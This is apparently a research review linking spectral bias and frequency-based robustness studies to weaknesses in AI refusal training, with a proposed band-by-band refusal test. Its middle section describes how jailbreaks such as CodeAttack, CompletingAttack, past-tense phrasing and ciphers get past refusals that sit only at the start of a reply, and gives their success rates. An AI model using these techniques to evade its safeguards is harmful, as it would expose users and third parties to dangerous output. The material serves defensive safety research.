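The sensitivity of a rule at a particular input is the number of features that would each change the decision if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, describe sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness, which makes it a natural substitute for function frequency. If refusing counts as +1 and answering as −1, average sensitivity equals Σ |S| λ_S², the average degree of the terms weighted by their squared strengths.

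Noise stability measures how consistent a rule's decisions are when many features can change at once. It is the average product of the decisions before and after each feature is flipped independently with probability p, which equals Σ (1 − 2p)^|S| λ_S². When p is 10%, a term of degree 1 keeps 80% of its contribution and a term of degree 5 keeps only 33%, so rules that rely on high-degree terms are less stable.

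The table applies these measures to five rules, with every combination of features equally likely.

| Rule | Degree | Average sensitivity | Inputs where no single flip matters | Decisions unchanged when each feature has a 10% chance of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if one feature is present | 1 | 1 | 0% | 90% |
| Refuse if both of two are present | 2 | 1 | 25% | 90.5% |
| The bomb-and-alarm rule | 2 | 2 | 0% | 82% |
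| Refuse if all of five are present | 5 | 0.31 | 81% | 97.4% |
| Refuse if an odd number of five are present | 5 | 5 | 0% | 66% |

The fourth rule has a high degree but looks easy by every other measure in the table, because only one of the 32 inputs has all five features. A model that never refused would be right 97% of the time. But at the one input with all five features, changing any of them changes the correct decision. Averages over all inputs are therefore a poor guide to safety when harm depends on a rare combination of features.

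Noise stability is practical for testers because they can estimate it from random rewrites of prompts, without computing any individual term. Suppose a model's refusal decisions stay the same 97.5% of the time when each feature has a 10% chance of flipping. The stability is then 0.95, and the formula implies that terms of degree 5 or more hold at most 7.4% of the total squared strength. This bound assumes that all feature combinations are equally common, which isn't true of real prompts, and like any average, it can miss rare harms.

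### The preference for simple rules

Most language models are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, first released in 2024, Vasudeva et al. changed individual tokens at random and measured the effect on the output. Transformers were less sensitive than several older kinds of network on both images and text. Lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness, and training models to be less sensitive made them even more robust.

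Hahn and Rofin (2024) offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Their main example was parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of ones. Flipping any symbol changes the answer, so a string of n symbols has a sensitivity of n. Attention averages over the whole input, so each symbol has an influence of only about 1/n. For one symbol to decide the answer, the network has to amplify tiny differences through layer normalisation, which rescales its internal values. Small changes to the weights disrupt this amplification. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long inputs, any transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must be brittle in this way. Such solutions exist, but training has trouble reaching them.

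Hahn and Rofin also tested what transformers do when the data leave some answers open. They generated random rules on strings of ten symbols, trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had the models label the rest. The models' completed rules were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was largest with the smallest training sets. They call this preference an analogue of spectral bias. Their proof covers very long inputs and single-output encoders, which are transformers that see the whole text at once, rather than the models that write replies one token at a time.

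Four papers from 2026 extend the idea but disagree about what to measure. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use the degree together with the number of nonzero terms. They proved an upper limit on a transformer's error on new data, provided that training finds a solution at least as small and as stable as one they constructed by hand. The limit rises as either number grows. They also trained small transformers on 8,192 examples of rules with degrees from 1 to 5, the highest degree at which they could get training to converge. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, and faster still for rules with more terms.

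Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that decisions requiring many conditions at once are the most fragile, such as those of a self-driving car that must weigh pedestrians, weather and visibility together. The five-condition refusal rule is hard by their measure, with a degree of 5 and 32 nonzero terms, but it is the easiest in the table by average sensitivity. Degree seems to be the better warning for rare harms, because a model that ignores them scores better on average sensitivity.

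Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, reject average sensitivity for different reasons. It does not extend easily to the continuous values inside real models, and its predictions are loose. They measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. A theorem based on average sensitivity allowed for as many as 1,024 highly influential tokens, more than the input contained, but they found only five to ten. The first and last tokens mattered most. Noise stability gave tighter limits on the strength of terms of degree 15 or more, by a factor of about two for BERT and nearly ten for RoBERTa. Measurements from real language models are unusual in this literature, but these concern general output, not refusal.

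Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, object to averaging sensitivity at all and instead count how many inputs have each level of it. They proved that a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have some long inputs on which no single change affects the output, and so cannot compute a rule that lacks such inputs. One such rule is "copy the first symbol", which has an average sensitivity of just 1. In practice, transformers learn that rule well at moderate lengths, because the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. For a network with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, the size of Llama 7B, the theorem's minimum number of insensitive strings is larger than the total number of possible strings unless the input has more than about 530 binary symbols. For safety, the measure is more useful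 than the theorem, since a tester can use it to look separately at the sensitivity of harmful prompts.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, also use average sensitivity, but they train transformers on inputs with some symbols flipped at random and the correct answers left unchanged. The transformers still learned parity rules that depended on a few symbols, and majority rules that depended on a small odd number of them. They generally failed on 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight symbols. In those cases, they learned a rule simpler than the true one, which was nearly as accurate as possible on noisy inputs but gave wrong answers on clean ones. Rewarding sensitivity during training fixed this in one carefully chosen case, but only within a narrow range of settings.

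The five-condition rule shows how this could affect refusal. If rewriting the safety examples flips each feature with probability p, a request that appears to meet all five conditions after rewriting also met them before with probability (1 − p)⁵. Once p exceeds about 13%, this drops below half, and the most accurate rule for the rewritten data is never to refuse. The threshold would be different for real safety data, where far more than one in 32 requests are harmful. The calculation still shows why a paraphrase that changes who the target is should not keep its old label.

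Transformers can still learn sensitive rules. Those in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) learned to decode QR codes at four levels of sensitivity, set by how much error correction the codes contained. They responded to the symbols that carried the message and ignored the redundant ones. Working in steps also helps. A model can compute parity by updating a running answer after each symbol, so that each step involves only two features. Hahn and Rofin trained such a model on strings of around 300 symbols and found none of the usual brittleness. Similarly, deciding whether to refuse should be easier for a model that first works out who the target is, although these experiments did not test refusal.

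### Variation along the text

A second substitute for frequency is how quickly a model's internal activity changes from one token to the next. In *Language Through a Prism* (2020), Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman recorded each neuron's activation at successive tokens and treated the series as a signal. They used a cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to split it into components ranging from slow to fast, and tested what each could predict. The slow components were good for identifying a document's topic and the fast ones for identifying parts of speech. Components in between were best for classifying what a speaker was doing in a dialogue, such as asking a question.

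When the language model BERT was trained with a layer that confined different neurons to different frequency bands, it was better at predicting missing words from distant context.

This is closer to input frequency than degree is, since it describes variation across a sequence. A tester could use it to check whether a model detects harm mainly through activations that change slowly with the topic or quickly with individual words. If refusal depended on the slow components, the model might miss one harmful sentence in a long, harmless document. The 2020 experiments did not examine refusal, though, and the method filters activations inside the model without offering a way to alter the prompt, so degree is more practical for testing text prompts.

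### Known gaps in text refusals

One of the clearest gaps concerns where in a reply the model refuses. In ordinary safety data, the safe response to a harmful request begins with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". Models trained on these examples learn to refuse at the start or not at all. Yuan and colleagues call this refusal position bias. They tested two released Llama 3 models on 800 queries from six kinds of attack. Of the smaller model's 480 refusals, 478 began within the first five tokens, as did 441 of the larger model's 443.

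An attacker who gets the model past the first few words of an answer therefore has a good chance of getting the rest of the answer. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task, so the harmful question appears only as the model fills in the code. CompletingAttack removes the formatting that marks a message as a user's question, and the model continues the message as ordinary text.

The proposed remedy, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. The first puts a random-length piece of a harmful reply before the safe response, which trains the model to switch to a safe response partway through. The second trains the model to produce "sorry" at every position in a harmful reply. Neither part trains the model to write the harmful text. The training used 3,000 harmful instructions for safety and 60,000 general examples to keep the model helpful.

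The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 70B, meaning the percentage of replies that human evaluators judged harmful. The researchers used 200 questions for most attacks and 50 for PAIR and AutoDAN.

| Attack | Standard safety training | With harmful beginnings | With "sorry" at every position | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
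| JailbreakChat | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| SelfCipher | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoDAN | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 70.6 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

Training on harmful beginnings stopped most of the completion attacks but did nothing against CodeAttack. Stopping CodeAttack required training at every position. Including harmful replies in the training data was not enough on its own. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, used the same safe and harmful replies and reduced most attacks, but not CodeAttack.

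Along with this improvement, refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. When the team added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, the refusal rate on the remaining questions fell to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Because the added examples and the test questions both came from XSTest, the method may work less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

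Refusal training also transfers unevenly between ways of phrasing a request. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got past refusals by translating requests into ciphers, computer code or languages with little training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2024 that putting a harmful request in the past tense could also get past refusals, and that adding past-tense examples to the fine-tuning data was an effective defence. But a model given decoupled refusal training with only English examples remained safe on crime-related prompts in French, Spanish, German and Chinese. All four languages have plenty of pretraining text, so this result is weak evidence that refusals transfer to rarer ones.

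### High degree or missing data?

Missing data are a better explanation of refusal position bias than degree. The models had almost no examples of stopping midway through a harmful reply and a great deal of pretraining on continuing whatever text came before. We can describe each moment in a reply by two features: whether the request is harmful, and whether the reply is just beginning. The correct rule, to refuse whenever the request is harmful, has degree 1, while the rule the models learned, to refuse when the request is harmful and the reply is just beginning, has degree 2. A preference for low-degree rules therefore does not explain the bias, since it should have favoured the correct rule.

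The same goes for tense and language. A request's tense usually doesn't affect whether the model should refuse it, so the correct rule is again the simpler one. A model that has seen harmful requests only in the present tense may still fail to recognise them in another form. If adding examples fixes the problem, there is no need to assume the rule was too complex to learn.

Degree is more useful for explaining over-refusal. Suppose the safety data contain "kill a neighbour" with a refusal and "start a process" with an answer, but neither of the mixed cases. A rule based only on the verb fits these data perfectly, and so does one based only on the target. A rule that gives the two equal weight also fits, and scores "kill a process" at 1/2. The data don't determine how the model should respond to "kill a process", so its bias toward simple rules influences what it does. The gap in the data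 and the bias then each partly explain a mistaken refusal, because complete data would have ruled it out and a different bias might have avoided it.

The XSTest result suggests that the bias is weak for rules this simple. Two hundred examples removed most of the added over-refusal from a 70-billion-weight model, so the model could evidently learn the distinction when given examples. The small transformers that Lintilhac and Shaikh trained struggled at degree 5, but they started from random weights and had to learn every feature from scratch.

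As with images, pretraining can make an intricate rule simple. A rule that recognises threats from verbs and targets needs a term that combines the two. If a pretrained model already has an internal feature for "threat of violence", the same rule has degree 1 in that feature. A tester who counts features in the wording of a prompt may therefore overestimate how hard the rule is for the model.

A controlled experiment could test whether a model's errors come from spectral bias or from gaps in its training data. Researchers would write requests whose harmfulness depends on one, two or more conditions, and train the model on equally many examples of each combination. If errors on new requests still rose with the number of conditions, missing combinations could not be the reason. If errors stayed level, developers could concentrate on finding the combinations that their data lack.

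## How image classifiers behave when trained on part of the spectrum

Research on image classifiers first suggested that training can make a model more robust at some input frequencies and less robust at others. Ford and colleagues had found that training a classifier on noisy images made it better at recognising noisy images and many blurred ones, but worse at recognising images with fog or low contrast. Yin and colleagues tried to explain this result in 2019. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes, had the same side effect, cutting accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe loss of contrast.

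The proposed explanation is that both methods teach a classifier to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. The classifier then copes well with noise and blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, but fog and contrast changes damage the low frequencies it relies on. These experiments did not involve refusal, so applying their results to safety training is an inference.

A classifier can shift its reliance between bands only if each band contains enough information to identify the picture. To check this, the team trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Low-pass filtered images looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy stayed above 30%. High-pass filtered images kept only detail that people could hardly see, and accuracy was above 50%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Ordinary training rewards any cue that predicts the label, including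 cues that slight damage to the picture would destroy.

### Building a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how many mistakes a finished classifier makes when a tester adds noise of a single frequency. For each frequency, the tester alters every image X by the formula

X′ = X + r·v·U

Here U is a stripe pattern of one frequency and direction, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. v sets the strength of the noise, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The tester treats each colour channel separately, runs the classifier on the altered images, and records the error rate in one cell of the chart. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the chart and the highest are at the edges.

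The strength v is a total over all the pixels, so the same v changes each pixel less in a larger image. Yin and colleagues used a strength of 4 for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. This changes a typical pixel by 0.125, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For their ImageNet maps, they used a strength of 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by only 0.07 because the images are 224 pixels wide.

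Heat maps also take a lot of computing. A 32-by-32 map has 1,024 cells, but opposite cells describe the same stripes, so there are 514 distinct patterns. Testing each pattern on the 1,000 test images used for CIFAR-10 takes about half a million classifications. The ImageNet maps covered only the central 63 by 63 cells but used the whole validation set of 50,000 images, so they took roughly 100 million. A vision-language model that writes a full reply to each image would need a much coarser test.

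The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. Noise training and adversarial training made classifiers far more robust at high frequencies, but narrowed the range of low frequencies at which they made few errors. A separate test confirmed the pattern. When random noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

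The team also made heat maps of a network's internal layers by measuring how much each layer's output changed instead of counting errors. A safety tester could do the same with an image encoder alone, without generating any replies. The map would show which frequencies disturb the encoder's output, but not whether the disturbance affects refusal.

Researchers still use heat maps to compare classifiers. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), for instance, applies them to classifiers with most of their weights removed and averages the performance loss across all cells. Such an average is useful for ranking models, but it could hide a serious weakness in a few cells.

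### What noise training gains and loses

To measure the trade-off on realistic corruptions, the researchers used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, with a new random strength each time. They also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an earlier team had tuned to improve accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast changes so it would not overlap with the test.

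The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
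| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Training with noise raised the classifier's average accuracy by six points but made it much worse on images with fog or low contrast. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 43% to 68% on images with shot noise and fell from 57% to 47% on images with fog.

Mean corruption error, or mCE, makes such losses easier to see. It is the average, across corruptions, of the model's error rate divided by a baseline model's, here the ordinary classifier's. The table multiplies this average by 100. Noise training cut errors on speckle noise from 30% to 8%, a ratio of 0.28, but raised errors on fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. The mCE for noise training is therefore only slightly better than the baseline's. Adversarial training has a worse mCE than ordinary training, despite higher average accuracy, because it adds errors where the ordinary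 classifier made few.

The same calculation for refusal would count a rise in attack success from 1% to 3% as heavily as a rise from 20% to 60%. It would help reveal bands where safety training had made a safe model worse, but it could exaggerate small changes.

Noise training changes more than a classifier's preference for certain frequencies, so the team also tested that preference directly. They put a filter in front of a classifier and trained the classifier on the filtered images. With a low-pass filter, accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on Gaussian blur but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, but much more on noise and blur than on fog. Limiting the frequencies a classifier can use is therefore enough to produce the trade-off, even without noise in the training images.

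AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, although its heat map showed that the classifier had become less robust at some frequencies. On ImageNet, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 51% to 59% but made the classifier slightly less accurate on images with zoom blur. Yin and colleagues credit the variety of its transformations, an idea that later augmentation methods develop.

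Training on a variety of corruptions does not always help much with a new one, however. In another experiment, the team trained classifiers on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur was 94%, 22 points higher than with ordinary training, but accuracy on fog was 91%, less than a point higher. The training images for the blur test included defocus blur, which is very similar to Gaussian blur, while those for the fog test probably included nothing so similar to fog. A safety team that trains on many alterations should therefore be cautious about assuming that the model can handle one it has not seen.

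### Why noise with fog's spectrum made fog worse

If classifiers are weak against fog because they lack low-frequency training, training them with low-frequency noise should help. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average and generated random noise with the same spectrum. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images containing this noise and tested it on fog.

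| Fog severity | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | Accuracy after training on fog-like noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 91 |
| 2 | 95 | 87 |
| 3 | 94 | 81 |
| 4 | 91 | 72 |
| 5 | 74 | 46 |

The training made the classifier worse at every severity, even though its heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves, as the researchers had intended.

They suggest that the cause is an asymmetry in natural images. High frequencies contain so little of a picture's energy that a classifier can learn to ignore them with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies. The linear model of refusal described earlier has the same asymmetry. Ignoring frequency 16 would lose 0.3% of the variation in the correct score, while ignoring frequency 1 would lose 75%.

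This account explains why it is hard to train a classifier to tolerate low-frequency noise, but not why training on the noise made the classifier worse at handling fog. One possible reason is that a spectrum records the strength of each wave but not its position. Real fog forms smooth patches and reduces contrast, while noise with the same spectrum is random. The classifier may have learned to discount the noise by relying on contrasts that fog weakens. The experiment did not test this explanation.

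The result means that noise with the right spectrum can't reliably replace real foggy, dim or washed-out pictures in safety data. A tester also can't assume that a model with a better heat map will behave better on the alterations users will produce.

### Why filtering failed as a defence

Several proposed defences against adversarial perturbations, the small changes an attacker makes to an image to cause a mistake, relied on JPEG compression and failed. They used it to remove fine detail before classification because many researchers believed the perturbations were mainly high-frequency.

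The spectrum of an attack depends on the model under attack. Yin and colleagues generated perturbations with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change small. The perturbations against the ordinary classifier had roughly equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of their energy was at high frequencies than in natural images. Those against the adversarially trained classifier were concentrated at low frequencies.

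An ordinary classifier is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can still exploit many others after the high ones are removed. The attacker may not need to know how the model works. Adding a single strong wave of certain frequencies to ImageNet pictures cut accuracy to below 10%, although people could still easily recognise what the pictures showed.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in vision-language models. They used projected gradient descent to attack answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The attacks succeeded more than 79% of the time whether they used all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones. Filtering images before they reach a multimodal model is therefore unlikely to stop someone who adapts the attack to the filter,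 although attacks on refusal could behave differently.

### How training data determine the frequencies a classifier uses

The choice of training images can make a classifier sensitive to a band of frequencies or almost insensitive to it. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed this by measuring margins. A classifier's margin in a band is the size of the smallest change to an image within that band that changes the classifier's answer, so a small margin means the classifier is sensitive to the band.

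On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. To test whether the networks' design caused this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern of margins largely reversed too, so it came mainly from the data. On CIFAR-10, margins were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the classifier used the whole spectrum.

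A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed became almost insensitive to high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images fell by only about 3%. But a network trained on the original images scored just 27.45% on the filtered ones, because it had come to depend on the fine detail that filtering removed.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then on filtered ones for a few more epochs with a small learning rate. This experiment, the closest of these to safety fine-tuning, shows that brief extra training on images containing only part of the spectrum can change which frequencies a finished model responds to. If safety images are all low-resolution, for example, fine-tuning might make refusal insensitive to fine detail, even when the harm in a request depends on it.

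Training only on high frequencies works much less well. In Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo's *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a network trained on high-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images scored about 15% on ordinary ones, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Yin and colleagues got above 50% on ImageNet because they applied the same filter to the training and test images. A classifier can learn from fine detail alone but may then fail on ordinary images.

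Training on one band can also change a model's behaviour in another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all the energy of the perturbations was at low frequencies, yet margins grew most at high frequencies. The spectrum of the added training images therefore does not reliably predict the frequencies at which a model will become more robust.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

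Studies of ordinary ImageNet classifiers seem to conflict on which frequencies the classifiers are most vulnerable to. Yin and colleagues' heat maps show high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the smallest margins at low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that sensitivity peaked at middle frequencies.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. A heat map uses one wave of fixed strength, chosen without regard to the picture. The margin method searches for the combination of waves within a band that most easily fools the classifier on a particular picture. Krishnamachari and colleagues calculate how steeply the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, take the Fourier transform of the result, and record the share of its energy at each frequency. This measures the effect of tiny changes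 and covers every frequency with a single calculation per image. But it requires access to the model's internals, and because it records only shares, it doesn't show how sensitive the model is overall.

The heat map's approach is the most relevant to accidental damage, such as that caused by a poor camera or heavy compression. Margins are more informative about deliberate attacks. Neither result can replace the other, because a frequency band that rarely causes accidental mistakes may still be easy to attack.

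### Does a low-frequency bias make classifiers robust?

After 2019, several teams tried to make classifiers more robust by encouraging them to use low frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether classifiers with a stronger low-frequency bias perform better. They compared 48 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their training. To measure the bias, they kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each image's frequency range, divided accuracy on these images by accuracy on clean ones, and averaged the four ratios.

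Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias correlated with robustness to adversarial attacks, but had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on new ordinary photographs, corrupted images, or sketches and other artistic versions of objects. Models that were better at using high frequencies also did better on everything except adversarial attacks, although the benefit levelled off. Even the best of them at using high frequencies could identify only 9% of images from those frequencies alone.

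These findings are strong evidence against treating low-frequency bias as a general remedy. They are weaker evidence about the trade-off between noise and fog, because the study averaged accuracy over many corruptions, and a model that gained on noise and lost on fog could still score near the average. The correlations also can't show whether changing a model's bias would change its robustness.

Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged sensitivity to chosen frequencies, and tested the resulting models on 25 ImageNet classes. One version of the penalty pushed the model towards low frequencies, and another pushed it towards spreading its sensitivity across the spectrum. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with corruptions at the second of five severity levels.

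| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 83.8 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Spread across all frequencies | 88.5 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Noise training | 84.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 58.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The second model relied on low frequencies but did slightly better against fog than the ordinary one, so that reliance alone does not make a classifier weak against fog. Noise training and adversarial training must therefore do some other harm, at least on these images. Yet fog did become harder for a classifier when Yin and colleagues filtered its input to force it to use low frequencies. Removing high frequencies altogether may do more damage than discouraging a model from relying on them.

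Spreading sensitivity across the spectrum gave the best results on fog and contrast, but only with a moderate penalty. Doubling the penalty lowered accuracy on fog to 40.5%, below the ordinary model's.

Not all kinds of augmentation favour low frequencies. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with different augmentations, then searched for the smallest set of frequencies that each classifier needed. Adversarial training and random resizing shifted this set towards low frequencies, while random rotation shifted it towards high ones. The experiment used only five ImageNet classes, but it is a reason not to guess a method's effect from the fact that it adds variety.

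### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Current multimodal models usually encode images with vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of the image. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary vision transformer relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one did.

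Changing the frequencies in the training data has uneven effects across the spectrum in transformers too. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a faster way to train the DINOv2 encoder using a frequency-based curriculum. Heat maps showed that the new encoder made fewer errors than the standard one across much of the spectrum, and far fewer at low-to-middle frequencies, but more between the middle and high frequencies.

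The CLIP encoder also seems most vulnerable to attacks at middle and high frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that small low-frequency perturbations barely changed CLIP's features, while attacks at middle and high frequencies changed them a lot. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning turned CLIP's first layer into a low-pass filter, roughly as one would expect from the classifier results. If a developer used an encoder fine-tuned this way in a multimodal model, the language model might receive less of the fine detail it needs to recognise some harmful images.

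Results for complete vision-language models are mixed. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on photographs and computer-generated scenes, using 78 altered versions of each image, and measured how much each alteration changed the log-probability of the correct answer. In three of the four combinations of model and image type, high-frequency alterations had the smallest effect, with an average change of 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.93 to 1.73 for low- and middle-frequency ones. They also cite a study of corrupted images, Usama, Asim and colleagues' *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (2025), as evidence that LLaVA-1.5 relies on low frequencies.

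Wani and colleagues, a team that shares several members with Bucarelli and colleagues, ran a more controlled test and reached a different conclusion. When they added random noise limited to particular frequency bands, high-frequency noise changed answers as readily as low-frequency noise. Bucarelli and colleagues did not match the strength of their alterations, so the high-frequency ones may have changed the images less.

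Bucarelli and colleagues attribute their result to the model's attention to the image. When they split their attention maps into frequency bands, the highest band held only 3% to 5% of the total energy. But they measured attention on a coarse grid of patches, 12 by 16 for the photographs. Such a grid can show at most eight cycles across the longer side. Pixel noise varies much faster than that, so the attention maps are weak evidence about how a model handles such noise.

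Adding polite filler to a question without changing its meaning reduced the variance of these changes by 70% to 81% in the larger Qwen model. Questions that required finer reasoning were more sensitive to altered images. Testers who compare refusal across bands should therefore use the same wording for every band, and repeat the comparison with other wordings before concluding that a band is safe.

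Classifying image corruptions by frequency also leaves out some of the most harmful ones. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a 2026 test of vision-language models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on a general question set by about 8 percentage points on average, but resampling and geometric distortions, such as stretching parts of the image, caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Stretching moves parts of the image around and doesn't belong to any one frequency band, so a test that only adds noise band by band would not cover it. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* proposes classifying corruptions by whether they damage shape or texture instead.

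## Measuring refusal one frequency band at a time

A tester can look for gaps in refusal training by altering one band of an input at a time and comparing the model's answers before and after the training. The filtering takes only a few lines of code, but a difference between bands is hard to explain because the size of the alteration, the model's ability to read the input, and the judge's mistakes can each produce one.

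The procedure below combines methods from research on image recognition, multimodal refusal and audio attacks:

1. Choose harmful requests and a matched set of harmless ones.
2. Decide whether the harm lies in the text, the image or the sound.
3. Alter one band at a time and keep everything else the same.
4. Run every version through the model from before safety fine-tuning and the model from after it.
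5. Calculate the coverage gap and the change in over-refusal for each band.

### Choosing matched requests

The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording, because over-refusal rarely shows up on very innocent ones. When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image to the requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46% on borderline questions but stayed at 2% on neutral instructions. They took their borderline and harmful requests from two halves of the OR-Bench benchmark that were built in the same way.

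The sample should also cover every category of harm. Zhang and colleagues initially used the first 100 questions in a file that turned out to be sorted by category, so they tested only deception and harassment. They then repeated the test with 30 questions from each of the ten categories.

A pilot run on ordinary inputs can show whether the requests leave enough room to measure a change. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to compare frequency bands in an attack on the speech model LLaMA-Omni. The model already gave harmful answers to 41% of plain spoken requests, and the attack raised this only to 61%. That 20-point difference was too small for the team to tell any band's effect from zero. A test for a coverage gap needs requests that the model often complied with before safety fine-tuning. If the model already refused most of them, the training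 could add little refusal in any band.

### Finding where the harm lies

If the written request is harmful by itself, any change in refusals comes from how the model reacts to the altered picture. This is the easiest case to interpret, but it may show the smallest effects. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which covers ten models, reports that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Even so, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%.

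With a neutral question, the ten models refused 10% to 93% of the time when the picture showed something harmful, and 61% to 100% of the time when it contained harmful writing. Small writing depends on high frequencies, while a large object may remain recognisable without them. A test that mixed the two kinds of picture could therefore make a band look dangerous merely because it carried the letters.

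Any change to the sound of a spoken request changes the request itself, so the tester has to check for each band that the speech is still intelligible. Results for harmful text, pictures and speech should stay separate, because an average could hide a gap in one of them.

### Dividing the spectrum into bands

Bands of equal width are a poor choice for images. Eight such bands in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would put roughly two-thirds of the energy, excluding average brightness, in the lowest band. Kitessa and Zhao instead used twelve bands whose edges grow by a constant factor:

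rₖ = (R_max)^(k/12)

Here rₖ is the upper edge of band k, and R_max is the highest frequency in the picture, about 158 cycles at this image size. The lowest band starts at 1 cycle, and each band's upper edge is about 1.5 times its lower edge. Average brightness falls outside all twelve bands, so a refusal test needs a separate condition for it.

To measure the energy in each band, Kitessa and Zhao converted the pictures to greyscale and faded them out towards the edges. The Fourier transform treats a picture as a repeating tile, so without the fading, a bright left edge that meets a dark right edge would add high frequencies that the scene doesn't contain.

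### Deciding how much noise to add

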